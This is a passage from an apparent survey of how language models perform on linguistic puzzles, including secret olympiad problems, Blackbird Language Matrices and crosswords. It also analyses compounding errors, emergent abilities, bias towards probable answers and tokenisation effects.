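This could mean the models knew the language or had seen the problem before. But the method treats every word as indivisible, so it classes some answerable questions as unanswerable. In the miniature problem, *selake* ("birds") occurs only in sentence 4, but a solver without that sentence could still build the word from *sela* and the *-ke* in *tomike*. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge this limitation. Because of it, a correct answer after a deletion doesn't show that the model used outside knowledge.

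### Secret problems and the olympiad's own jury

In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) tested models on the five individual problems of the 2026 IOL before the contest in Bucharest that summer. Members of the olympiad's jury and problem committee uploaded the problems to private storage, where neither the competitors nor the other organisers could see them.

The problems covered the sounds and spelling of Central Alaskan Yup'ik, colour terms in Yélî Dnye, sentence structure in Iquito, family terms in Sakurabiat, and verbs in Komnzo. Contestants have six hours and must explain the rules they find, using only concepts taught at school. The jury awards up to 20 points per problem, some for the answers and some for each rule in the explanation.

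Over a month, 46 teams submitted small models that had to run on one modest graphics processor within 30 minutes. The researchers also tested 15 existing models without those limits. They then chose five systems for the jury to mark, using the same marking schemes as for the students. At least two jurors marked each problem, knowing that the solutions came from AI systems but not which system wrote each one.

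| System | Yup'ik | Yélî Dnye | Iquito | Sakurabiat | Komnzo | Jury's total | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.5 | 10.5 | 15.5 | 19 | 16 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13 | 9 | 15 | 13 | 10.5 | 60.5 | 56.4 |
| Best of four mid-size open models | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 20.3 | 33.5 |
| Competition winner | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 19.8 |
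| Competition, 11th place | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 14.6 |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points, well above the lowest gold medal score of 70, and would have placed fourth among the 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash narrowly reached the silver level, which began at 58.4. The other three systems fell below the 35.3 points needed for an honourable mention, and both competition entries would have ranked in the bottom 5%.

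For the third system in the table, the researchers checked four open models' answers to each task against the official solution and kept the best. No one could use this system in practice because it needs the official solutions, and even with them it earned only 20 points.

The jury graded only one set of solutions to five problems from each system, so Claude's exact place could easily have been different. But its result probably wasn't just a lucky run. In a separate experiment, Claude's automatic score averaged 60.1 over three runs, close to the 61.0 it scored in the main test before the researchers cleaned up the format of its answers.

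The jury graded only the two commercial models with the highest automatic scores, so GPT-5.6 Sol, which came third, has no jury score. The researchers left out Claude Fable 5 because using it would have meant letting its developer retain the data. We therefore don't know how the strongest models of late 2026 would do, but they would presumably at least match Claude Opus 4.8's score.

### Automatic scores and answer formats

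The automatic score put the five systems in the same order as the jury did, but it overrated the three weaker ones by about 13 points and underrated the two stronger ones by about 4. It combines the share of answers that are exactly right with a measure of how many short letter sequences each answer shares with the correct one:

automatic score = √(exact match × letter overlap)

The competition winner's geometric mean is √(12.4 × 31.6), or about 19.8. Letter overlap gives credit to answers that contain the right word with the wrong grammar. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 once translated "your iguana" into Ulwa as *kahmana* instead of *kahmanama*. Most of the letters match, but the model used the wrong form of the possessive marker and put it in the wrong place. Khouja and colleagues use exact match for this reason.

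The automatic score also excludes the explanations, so a system gets no more credit for stating a rule correctly than for giving a nonsensical explanation.

A low automatic score can partly reflect demands other than reasoning, such as formatting the answer. Claude Opus 4.8's exact-match score rose from 53% to 68% after a program removed superfluous labels and other formatting from its answers. Among the small models, the competition winner scored more than twice as high as the organisers' best example system, although both used the same 14-billion-parameter model. The leading teams put much of their effort into extracting clean answers. Most also changed a default setting that penalises repetition, because words in these languages often repeat the same letters. Fine-tuning on past problems brought no improvement.

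The small models showed a more basic weakness on Komnzo. They did best at translating from Komnzo into English, but none of the top ten teams got a single answer exactly right when translating from English into Komnzo. A solver can often translate into English by recognising a few parts of each word, but producing a correct Komnzo verb requires all the parts in the right order.

### What the explanations revealed

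The jury also compared the models' explanations with those it usually receives from students. Students tended to find one compact set of rules for the whole problem, while the models' explanations often went task by task and sometimes contradicted themselves.

In the Yélî Dnye problem, some colour terms come from doubling a word, and others from comparing the colour with something. In the earlier tasks, Gemini 3.6 Flash had this backwards, saying that the names of objects came from doubling the colour terms. It gave the correct rule in the fourth task, which was to explain how the colour terms are formed, but hadn't used that rule to answer the other questions.

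The prompts probably contributed to these contradictions. The researchers asked for a separate explanation with each task, whereas a student writes one for the whole problem and can notice a conflict. The fourth question may also have helped Gemini by pointing it towards the colour terms. It would be fairer to ask the model for all the answers and one explanation together.

Prompting is a less likely explanation for missed patterns. In the Komnzo problem, verbs about the more distant past contain an *-a-*. None of the systems identified it as a separate part of the word, although some students did. Gemini also divided two Komnzo verbs in the wrong place. It took the stem for "call" to be *-näs-* instead of *-s-*, so it needed a sound change to explain why the *n* was missing from one of the verbs. Its rules could account for both forms, but the correct analysis doesn't need that exception.

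The weaker systems made cruder mistakes, and some invented words or sounds that weren't in the data. The competition winner wrote that the Iquito verb "typically" follows the subject, although it does so in every example. A solver who says "typically" hasn't committed to a rule, and the jury expects contestants to state exactly what the data support.

Across the marking schemes for all five problems, the rules and answers that few students got right were often the ones that few models got right (a correlation of 0.57), but the Komnzo problem was easier for the models and the Iquito problem was easier for the students.

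### What the models knew about the five languages

Secrecy means that models can't have memorised the solutions, but they may still know something about the languages. All five languages have short articles on English Wikipedia, and small amounts of text in Yup'ik and Yélî Dnye appear in public web collections used for training. Sánchez and colleagues looked for signs that this knowledge had helped the models.

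Nine large models first answered multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would score 25%. They scored between 73% and 94% on facts such as where a language is spoken, and between 38% and 75% on picking out a real word of the language. The word test may overstate the models' vocabulary, because some of the wrong options were scrambled strings such as "paaaaajp" that don't look like words in any language.

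Knowledge of the languages correlated only weakly with scores on the problems (0.38 across the nine models). Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the problems but identified only 53% of the real words. Kimi K2.6 identified 73% of them, but its automatic score on the problems was 30 points lower than Claude's.

The researchers then removed the names of the languages and the background information from the problems. Claude's average score fell by 3 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 6, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 7. None of these changes was statistically significant. Of the five languages, only Yélî Dnye showed a clear effect, with an average drop of 6 points. The simple explanation is that removing the name took away a clue any solver could have used, since *dnye* means "language" and one question asked for the meaning of *nkéli dnye* ("English language").

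Sánchez and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the languages doesn't determine success. The evidence gives this some support, but the test was not very sensitive. The uncertainty around Claude's result ranges from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 10. The test also left the words unchanged, so a model that recognised Yup'ik could still use what it had learned about the language. Respelling the 2026 problems, as in LINGOLY-TOO, would be a stronger test.

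Sánchez and colleagues ran the same models on *Linguini* (2024), a public set built from earlier IOL problems. Claude Opus 4.8 got 27% of the answers exactly right, compared with 68% on the secret problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 34%, compared with 43%. This is some indirect evidence that the models did not rely on memorised solutions, because memorisation should have helped them more on the public set. However, the prompts and questions differed, so the two sets may not be equally hard.

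### The same problems as matching puzzles

Claude did worst on the Yélî Dnye problem and best on the Sakurabiat problem, both of which used the Match-Up format. To compare the formats directly, Majmudar and colleagues converted 96 Rosetta Stone problems from UKLO into Match-Up versions by adding the answers to the examples and shuffling the English sentences.

A Match-Up problem that UKLO set in 2015 shows how these puzzles work:

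| | English | | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cat saw the mouse. | A | Alicja zobaczyła sąsiada. |
| 2 | Peter bought the sausage. | B | Kot zjadł kiełbasę. |
| 3 | Alice bought the cheese. | C | Piotr kupił kiełbasę. |
| 4 | Alice saw the neighbour. | D | Mysz zobaczyła sąsiada. |
| 5 | The mouse saw the neighbour. | E | Kot zobaczył mysz. |
| 6 | The cat ate the sausage. | F | Alicja kupiła ser. |

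"Piotr" looks like "Peter", so C goes with 2. Sentence B shares *kiełbasę* with C but has no name, so it goes with 6, the only other sentence about a sausage. That makes *kot* "cat", so E goes with 1. As in a cryptic clue, an early mistake can lead to others. A solver also can't get exactly one pair wrong, because a translation given to the wrong sentence is no longer available for the right one.

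Two experienced high school solvers tried 16 of the problems in each format, never seeing both versions of the same problem. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried those 16 and another 14. Majmudar and colleagues report that the people and the models tended to solve a Match-Up problem completely or not at all.

The separate results for the 14 extra problems mostly fit this description. Of the models' 28 Match-Up scores, 22 were 0% or 100%, and the other six ranged from 5% to 90%. On the original versions, the same models scored between 56% and 100%. There is much less evidence about people, because each of their results is an average over only two problems. Most of these averages were 100%. Two were 50%, which would fit one complete solution and one complete failure.

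The scoring method may have increased the number of zero scores. If a model listed its matches in alphabetical order, Majmudar and colleagues assumed the answer was not a real attempt and gave it 0%, even if some of the pairs were correct.

In interviews, the two students said they looked for names and repeated strings, and sometimes paired long sentences with long ones. These are surface patterns, but a good solver can use them to form a first guess and then check it against the grammar. Problems about word structure often have short phrases and no names, so they offer fewer clues. On one of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96% in the Rosetta Stone format and 0% in the Match-Up version. It could evidently work out most of the grammar when it had the translations, so it probably failed at matching more because it couldn't find a starting point than because it couldn't work out the grammar.

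## Blackbird Language Matrices: grammar as a pattern-completion puzzle

In a Blackbird Language Matrix, the solver reads seven sentences and picks the eighth from a list. Linguistics olympiad problems require the solver to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language, but these puzzles use languages the model has already been trained on. The difficulty is in how the grammar changes from one sentence to the next. Small networks trained on these puzzles have done well, but the way the puzzles are built makes it hard to tell what the networks learned.

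Blackbird Language Matrices take their format from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a 1938 intelligence test in which each item is a grid of pictures with one missing. *Blackbird Language Matrices* (Merlo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a red dot moves one place clockwise in each picture from left to right, and a blue square moves one place anticlockwise from top to bottom. The solver has to notice both movements without being told, then choose the picture that continues them. *Blackbird's language matrices (BLMs)*, by Merlo, An and Rodriguez (2022), introduced the version that uses sentences. The name "Blackbird" is presumably a play on "Raven".

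### An agreement puzzle

In English, a verb agrees in number with its subject, even when other nouns come between them. One puzzle builds a sequence on this rule:

| | Sentence | Subject | First noun in between | Second noun in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer with the program is broken. | singular | singular | – |
| 2 | The computers with the program are broken. | plural | singular | – |
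| 3 | The computer with the programs is broken. | singular | plural | – |
| 4 | The computers with the programs are broken. | plural | plural | – |
| 5 | The computer with the program of the experiment is broken. | singular | singular | singular |
| 6 | The computers with the program of the experiment are broken. | plural | singular | singular |
| 7 | The computer with the programs of the experiment is broken. | singular | plural | singular |
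| 8 | ? | | | |

The subject changes number on every line, and the first noun between the subject and the verb changes number every two lines. A second noun appears from line 5 onward and is always singular. Line 8 therefore needs a plural subject, a plural first noun and a singular second noun, with a plural verb to match the subject.

| Option | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| The computers with the programs of the experiment are broken. | Nothing |
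| The computers with the programs and the experiment are broken. | "And" joins two nouns where the pattern needs "of" |
| The computers with the programs are broken. | The second noun in between is missing |
| The computers with the program of the experiment are broken. | The first noun in between should be plural |
| The computers with the programs of the experiments are broken. | The second noun in between should be singular |
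| The computers with the programs of the experiments is broken. | The verb agrees with none of the nouns |
| The computers with the program of the experiments is broken. | The verb agrees with "program" |
| The computers with the programs of the experiment is broken. | The verb agrees with "experiment" |

The first four wrong options are acceptable English but don't fit the sequence. The three ending in "is broken" violate the agreement rule, and two of those also have a noun in the wrong number. A solver's wrong answers can therefore suggest whether it has trouble with grammar or with the sequence.

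### Phenomena, languages and data

Merlo and colleagues describe seven kinds of matrix in six languages, though no kind exists in all six.

| Phenomenon | Example | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | The computers with the program are broken. | English, French, Italian, Romanian |
| Change-of-state verbs | The teacher opened the door. The door opened. | English, Italian, Turkish, Hebrew |
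| Verbs like "roll" | The man rolled the dice. The dice rolled. | English |
| Verbs that can drop their object | The artist paints this door. The artist paints. | English, Italian |
| Verbs like "spray" and "load" | The student sprays the paint onto the wall. The student sprays the wall with the paint. | English |
| Sequence of tenses | If I were rich, then I would be happy. | Italian |
| Tenses and agreement combined | If you had been good, then you would have been rich. | Italian |

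Two of these kinds are nearly a matched pair. Removing the teacher from "The teacher opened the door" makes the door the subject, whereas removing the door from "The artist paints this door" leaves the artist as the subject. The two matrices follow the same pattern for six lines and differ only in the seventh, which shows who or what remains. The kind of sentence that correctly completes one matrix is a wrong option in the other.

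To build a matrix, linguists first write a template like the one for the computers. They then collect a few starting sentences from text collections or earlier psychology experiments, or write their own. One, from an Amazon review, was about spritzing fish with low-fat oil. A small language model suggests other words for each position, and the researchers keep those that make sense. Finally, a program assembles the sentences into thousands of puzzles. According to Idiap's *BLM-AgrF (Blackbird Language Matrices Subject-Verb agreement in French)* page, the current French agreement puzzles have different answer options from those An, Jiang and colleagues (2023) published, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

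Most of the puzzles come in three levels of word variation. In Type I, the same words recur throughout, as in the computer puzzle. Type II varies some of them, and in Type III nearly every line has new words. Successive lines in one spray/load puzzle are about monks sowing grain, air pumped into a stove and contents stuck in a box, and the correct answer is "The tomatoes splatter water all over the grill". A solver that relied on repeated words would do well on Type I and fail on Type III, while one that had learned the grammatical pattern should manage both.

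The levels control repetition within a puzzle, but they don't keep the test words out of the training data. Merlo and colleagues split the puzzles at random, and the English change-of-state puzzles use only 30 verbs, so nearly all of those verbs must appear in both the training and test sets. Success on Type III is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than success on a disjoint split, such as the one Efrat and colleagues used for crosswords.

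### Training a small solver

In the main experiments, the language model only converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. A separate small network takes the embeddings of the seven given sentences, predicts the embedding of the missing one, and picks the option that best matches its prediction. Merlo and colleagues used embeddings from two small models, Electra and OpenAI's original GPT of 2018, and trained the network on 2,000 puzzles at a time.

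The simplest network did fairly well on most kinds of puzzle. Its hardest test with spray/load verbs was to train on Type I and solve Type III, where its F1 score was above 40%, while guessing among the nine options would be right 11% of the time. More varied training data didn't reliably help. On the agreement puzzles, training on Type I often gave the best results even on the other types. Agreement puzzles in Romanian were harder than those in the other three languages.

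In the agreement puzzles, the network's most common mistake was choosing a sentence in which a noun between the subject and the verb had the wrong number. These sentences are grammatical, so Merlo and colleagues conclude that the network had learned the grammar but not the logic of the sequence. With change-of-state verbs, it typically erred by choosing a sentence like "The student broke" where the pattern called for "The vase broke".

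The agreement result has a simpler explanation, however. In the agreement template, the correct answer always has a plural verb, and all three ungrammatical options have a singular one. A network could rule out those three by learning that the answer ends in "are" or another plural verb, without comparing the verb with its subject. More generally, the correct answer has the same grammatical form in every puzzle built from the template, so a network trained on 2,000 of them could learn that form and make little use of the seven lines.

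The paper's interpretation of the spray/load errors is also questionable. It treats the most common ones as grammatical sentences that don't fit the sequence, but its examples include the ungrammatical "Farmers have to squirt a tiny bit of oil everything".

Training a single network on both change-of-state and object-dropping verbs could test whether it has just learned what form the answer takes. The right form for one kind of verb is wrong for the other, so the network would have to use the seventh line or its knowledge of the verbs. Merlo and colleagues report separate results for the two kinds. An even simpler control would be to remove all seven lines.

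### Information present and information used

If a second program can tell from a model's embedding whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the embedding contains that information. To show that a solver uses it, researchers also need evidence that the solver's answer depends on it. They could, for example, change only that information and check whether the answer changes.

Merlo and colleagues first tested whether the embeddings contained the information. They trained a network to compress each Electra embedding from 768 numbers to five, and then to pick the sentence with the same pattern of phrases as the original from a set of eight. A pattern might be a plural subject followed by a singular noun and then a plural verb. The F1 scores ranged from 90% for Romanian agreement to 98% for Italian object-dropping verbs, far above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

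They also changed the five numbers one at a time. In the French agreement sentences, changing the first made the network confuse patterns that differed only in whether the second noun between the subject and verb was singular or plural. Changing the second or third made it confuse singular subjects and verbs with plural ones. So the compressed version carried these distinctions, although some of them may have come from visible cues such as plural endings or verb forms.

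To connect this information to the puzzle, Merlo and colleagues built a solver with two levels, trained together. The first level compresses each of the seven sentences to five numbers, and the second predicts the answer from the resulting 35. The simple network used 5,376 numbers. The two-level solver did better on several kinds of puzzle, particularly when trained on Type III, and made far fewer agreement errors. They conclude that the solver detects and uses the grammatical information.

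The experiments establish that the information is present, but the evidence that the solver uses it is indirect. The second level receives information about the seven sentences only through the 35 numbers, so it must use something in them. However, the researchers changed individual numbers only in the network that matched sentences, not in the one that solved puzzles. They didn't test, for instance, whether switching a subject from singular to plural inside the solver changed its answer accordingly. The solver is also an addition to the language model, so its success can't show whether Electra or GPT uses the same information when processing text on its own.

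### Prompted language models

Jiang and Merlo (2025), in *Analogical Structure, Minimal Contextual Cues and Contrastive Distractors*, gave matrices directly to eight language models. Their puzzles tell the same short story twice with different words:

1. The man rolled the dice.
2. The man did it.
3. The dice was in the cup.
4. The dice rolled in the cup.
5. The explorer rolled the mat.
6. The explorer did it.
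7. The mat was into a pillow.
8. ?

The answer is "The mat rolled into a pillow". The wrong options include "The explorer rolled into a pillow", which gives the explorer the mat's role, and "The man rolled in the cup", which also goes back to the first story.

The table gives F1 scores for six of the models, which were asked to reason step by step. In the shuffled version, the seven sentences are in random order. In the last column, the first story is missing.

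| Model | Full puzzle, no examples | Shuffled, no examples | Full puzzle, five examples | Second story only, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 85% | 69% | 94% | 100% |
| o3-mini | 75% | 43% | 89% | 99% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74% | 61% | 88% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 45% | 90% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30% | 34% | 96% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 12% | 46% | 88% |

For comparison, a small network using embeddings from the model BERT scored 95% after training on 100 puzzles and 98% after training on 1,000. Jiang and Merlo caution that this compares two ways of learning and doesn't measure the general ability of language models, since the prompted models weren't trained on the puzzles.

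Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 30% to 96% with five examples, probably because they showed it what the task was. Five examples are hardly enough to teach it the grammar of "roll". The prompt describes the task as a puzzle and requests the best sentence that could follow the others, but doesn't mention a pattern, so a model might reasonably look for a sentence that continues the story. Llama also had to write out its chosen sentence, and anything that didn't match an option counted as an error.

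With five examples, removing the first story also helped every model in the table, although the missing sentence was the same. This is probably because options about the man and the dice no longer had any connection to the puzzle. Without examples, the effect was mixed. Removing the story lowered o3's score to 75% but raised Llama 3.3 70B's to 70%.

The scores for o3 are less certain than the table suggests. The same paper's breakdown of o3's errors lists 55% correct answers on the full puzzle and 24% on the shuffled one, which doesn't fit F1 scores of 85% and 69%. But both sets of figures show that the order of the sentences mattered.

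The trained network was much less sensitive to order. With 1,000 training puzzles, its error rate stayed below 3.3% in every version, including the shuffled one. It may still have used the pattern, because a solver can work out which sentence is missing from the set with the others in any order. But a network that had learned the fixed form of the answer would also be insensitive to order. With less training, order could matter a great deal. On puzzles with verbs like "bake", scores were 22 to 34 points higher for the ordered version at several training sizes.

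Jiang and Merlo also trained the network on puzzles that use one verb throughout and tested it on puzzles that use a different verb in each story, and vice versa. It transferred well in both directions after 100 to 200 training puzzles. They take this to confirm that the network had learned structural relationships rather than surface patterns. The result does rule out that it relied on both stories having the same verb, but both sets of puzzles draw on the same 18 verbs and have the same form of answer.

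The two papers also disagree about the role of analogy. Jiang and Merlo call the parallel between the stories the main reason the network learns from so few examples. Merlo and colleagues, citing that study, write that manipulating the parallel doesn't seem to be useful. The scores partly support both views, since the parallel gave the trained network a small advantage at some training sizes but made the puzzle harder for models prompted with examples.

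None of the models in either paper is from 2026. Since o3 and Llama 3.3 70B scored about 95% with five examples, the strongest current models would probably score well on these puzzles too.

### Testing grammar directly

Researchers can test grammar without a matrix by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, such as "The computers with the programs of the experiment are broken" and the same sentence with "is" instead of "are". *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) describes this method. Unlike asking the model which sentence is grammatical, the comparison avoids extra demands such as choosing between numbered options. BLiMP, a collection of such pairs, covers 67 grammatical patterns, compared with the seven kinds of matrix.

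To solve a matrix, the solver has to identify the phrases in several sentences, track how each one changes across them and combine the changes in a new sentence. With six to ten options, guessing also succeeds much less often than the 50% expected on a pair. The labelled errors give some indication of what went wrong.

But a low score on a matrix is harder to interpret, because most of the additional difficulty has nothing to do with grammar. A model that can apply the agreement rule correctly may still fail because it doesn't track when "program" becomes "programs", or doesn't treat the sentences as a sequence. Some of the sentences are also odd. "The mat was into a pillow" isn't normal English, and two linguists who checked a sample of the generated sentences gave "The numbers rolled into a pillow" full marks for grammar and the lowest mark for sense. Neither paper reports how well people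 solve the matrices, so it isn't clear how difficult they are for a fluent speaker.

Using both tests on the same sentences would make the errors easier to interpret. If a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The computers with the programs of the experiment", but chooses the option with "program" in the matrix, its problem is probably with the sequence. If it also gives "is" the higher probability in the pair, the problem is more likely agreement.

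## Why puzzles expose errors that ordinary questions miss

A Blackbird matrix can test the same agreement rule as a pair of sentences, but it gives a solver more ways to fail, as do the other puzzles. Many require a chain of steps in which one mistake can make the answer wrong. Often the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Some puzzles depend on single letters, which a language model doesn't receive, and most accept only an answer that meets several conditions.

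| Puzzle | Demands besides language | Control against patterns and memory | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuses | Eyesight, re-cutting letters | Words missing from the fine-tuning set | Qwen 3.8 Max, 57% of a hard picture set (November 2026) |
| Cryptic crosswords | Spelling, many steps per clue | Withheld answers, newly published puzzles | GPT-6 Astra, 21 perfect grids out of 21 (October 2026) |
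| New riddles and word games | Searching through many candidates | New puzzles, decoy answers | GPT-5.6 Sol, 89% of the Dutch three-clue puzzles (2026) |
| Altered riddles | Setting aside a remembered answer | Matched pairs | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 86% without extended reasoning (2026) |
| Puns | Knowing how words sound | False puns that differ by a word | GPT-5.1, 79% of real puns accepted and 91% of false ones rejected (2026) |
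| Olympiad problems | Working out rules, exact answer formats | Secret problems, respelled languages | Claude Opus 4.8, 79.5 points out of 100, a gold-medal score (2026) |
| Blackbird matrices | Tracking changes across sentences | Wrong options that each break a different part of the pattern | Llama 3.3 70B, F1 score of 96% with five examples (2025) |

The last column doesn't rank the puzzles by difficulty, because the tests differ in their scoring, in the models they include and in whether those models could reason before answering. Only the crossword test included GPT-6.

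### Errors multiply

A solver that gets each of t independent steps right with probability p gets them all right with probability pᵗ. At 90% per step, the chance of getting six steps right is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Chatterjee makes the same calculation for a crossword with 30 clues, where a solver with 97% accuracy per clue has a 40% chance of completing a perfect grid. The *Times* championship ranks any grid with an error below every perfect one. In the 2026 qualifying round, the fourth-fastest human finisher solved 89 of 90 clues and dropped to 61st place, and only 57 people went through.

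The Italian rebuses follow this formula closely. They have about three definitions each, so the cube of a model's accuracy on definitions should roughly equal the share of first passes it gets fully right. The cubes are 17% for GPT-4o, 29% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59% for the fine-tuned Phi-3 Mini, and Sarti and colleagues measured 15%, 28% and 56%. Claude's fall from 66% on definitions to 28% on first passes therefore comes mostly from errors compounding across definitions, rather than from a separate difficulty with assembling the pieces.

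Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. The number of steps at which a solver's chance of a perfect run falls to one half is

t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If errors at each step are independent, a model has about a 50% chance of completing 7 steps without a mistake at 90% accuracy per step, 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Small gains in accuracy per step matter much more for a long task than for a short one.

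The steps aren't independent, though. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models had all the knowledge they needed and didn't have to plan. Qwen3 32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the earlier conversation, models made more new mistakes, so an error can cause more errors as well as spoil the final answer. Earlier errors didn't have this effect on models that reasoned before answering.

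In a crossword, the dependence between steps can also help, because a crossing letter may show that an earlier answer was wrong and let the solver change it. The formula underestimates how well a solver does if it corrects its errors.

### Sudden failure and sudden success

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look abrupt. The table applies the same formula to a 30-clue grid.

| Clues solved | Perfect grids |
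|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 97% | 40% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.8% | 94% |

A score that counted only perfect grids would stay near zero until a solver got 90% of clues right, then rise rapidly. Darmok's daily record shows the steep part of this rise. In the first 39 days, it solved 98.0% of clues and completed 59% of grids perfectly. In the last 43 days, it solved 99.8% of clues and 95% of grids were perfect, so a gain of less than two percentage points in clue accuracy eliminated most of the imperfect grids.

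Failure can look just as sudden when the puzzles get longer. A solver that gets 95% of steps right completes 90% of two-step puzzles but only 5% of sixty-step ones, even though its accuracy on each step is the same.

This effect was at the centre of a debate about "emergent abilities", which are abilities that seem to be absent in smaller models and then appear unpredictably in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps mostly came from the scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability p, the two ways of scoring an answer of L tokens are approximately

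share of answers exactly right = pᴸ

average number of wrong tokens = L(1 − p)

As p rises, the first quantity stays near zero and then shoots up, while the second falls in a straight line. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with GPT-3 models of different sizes on multiplication and addition. When they scored answers by exact match, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers appeared suddenly in the larger models. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In a large collection of published tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

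Later work found jumps that scoring can't explain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) followed models through pretraining. Accuracy on MMLU's exam questions stayed at the guessing level of 25% until the models' average error in predicting text fell below a certain threshold. The probability the models gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, also started to rise only then. The Brier score, another continuous measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a model is getting better at the task.

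Chance in training also affects how sudden progress looks. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition that differed only in their random starting conditions. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups. One was good at adding numbers longer than those in training, and the other was bad at it. Progress with size looked smooth or sudden depending on which runs a researcher plotted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps.

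A large rise in exact-match scores on puzzles needn't reflect an equally large rise in ability. T5 solved 7.6% of cryptic clues with withheld answers in 2021, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 71% of new clues in 2026. If solving a clue took four equally hard steps, a large but less dramatic rise in the success rate per step, from about 53% to 92%, would be enough to produce that difference.

### When the likely answer is wrong

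The correct answer to most questions is also a likely piece of text. "Supraspinatus" is a natural word to write after a description of shoulder pain, so a model trained to predict text tends to give the answer that the medical facts support. Puzzle setters try to write questions whose likely answer is wrong.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and four colleagues predicted that a system trained to predict text would be more accurate when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference. In one test, the model had to swap every article with the word before it, so that "She distributed items the around room the" became "She distributed the items around the room". The rule works equally well on a jumble of words, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less accurate when the correct output was an unlikely sentence. Both models were also less accurate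 at decoding ciphers when the answer was improbable. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words.

Suppose a solver's work on a cipher makes the correct answer ten times as likely as a familiar alternative, but the familiar one is a hundred times as common in text. If the solver combines these two ratios, it will prefer the familiar answer by ten to one. Combining them makes sense when reading a smudged word in a letter, but a cipher has only one correct reading, however odd.

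McCoy and his colleagues also found that models did better on common tasks than on rarer versions of them. Models were better at sorting words alphabetically than in reverse, and at forming acronyms from first letters than from second letters. The rarer tasks are hardly any harder for a solver that has learned to follow instructions in general.

A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On the original tasks, the gap between common and rare versions almost disappeared. For acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, although it used far more tokens on second letters. A gap returned on harder tasks, such as sorting a list of words that all began with "i". The probability of the answer still had a large effect. On ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged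 from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

These tests are two years old, and stronger models may show smaller effects. But *ReverseMath* (2026) found a similar problem in mathematics. It rewrites known problems so that a different quantity becomes the unknown, and models sometimes still give the original answer. In one case, a model correctly worked out −1, wrote that the number couldn't be negative, and then reached the original answer with the false equation "100-|-1|=20". Models gave the original answer more often on older problem sets, as we'd expect if those problems and their answers were in the training data.

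The altered riddles are designed to exploit the same weakness, and Fascendini and colleagues connect their results to McCoy's work. The eleven models that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested were nearly perfect on famous logic puzzles but did worse than people on altered versions. False puns and the likely-sounding sentences that GPT-4o proposed for Italian rebuses also fit this pattern.

### Tokens instead of letters

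The software that prepares text for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, splits "undeclared" into three tokens:

unde | cl | ared

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) asked a language model how many letters a 10-letter word has, and the model answered 11. The model receives a number for each token in the word. Those numbers don't show that the first token has four letters, so the model must learn this from other text.

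Larni and colleagues tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Without reasoning, the models gave the right length for 98% of English words that were a single token, but for only 46% of those with six or more. Longer words have more tokens, so length alone could explain part of this drop. Comparing English words with random strings of the same length controls for this. Tokenisers cut random strings into smaller pieces, with about 1.9 letters per token instead of 3.2, so each token hides fewer letters. Across the six tasks, most comparisons showed no significant difference, but the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 that were significant. If unfamiliarity were the main problem, the random strings should have been harder.

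A model can get around the grouping of letters into tokens by spelling a word out, because each letter then becomes a separate token. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, asked six models to count letters in "raspberry" and in invented words such as "waspbewwy". They also recorded how often each model spelled the word out in its visible answer when its reasoning mode was off.

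| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Spelled out, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99% | 96% | 100% |
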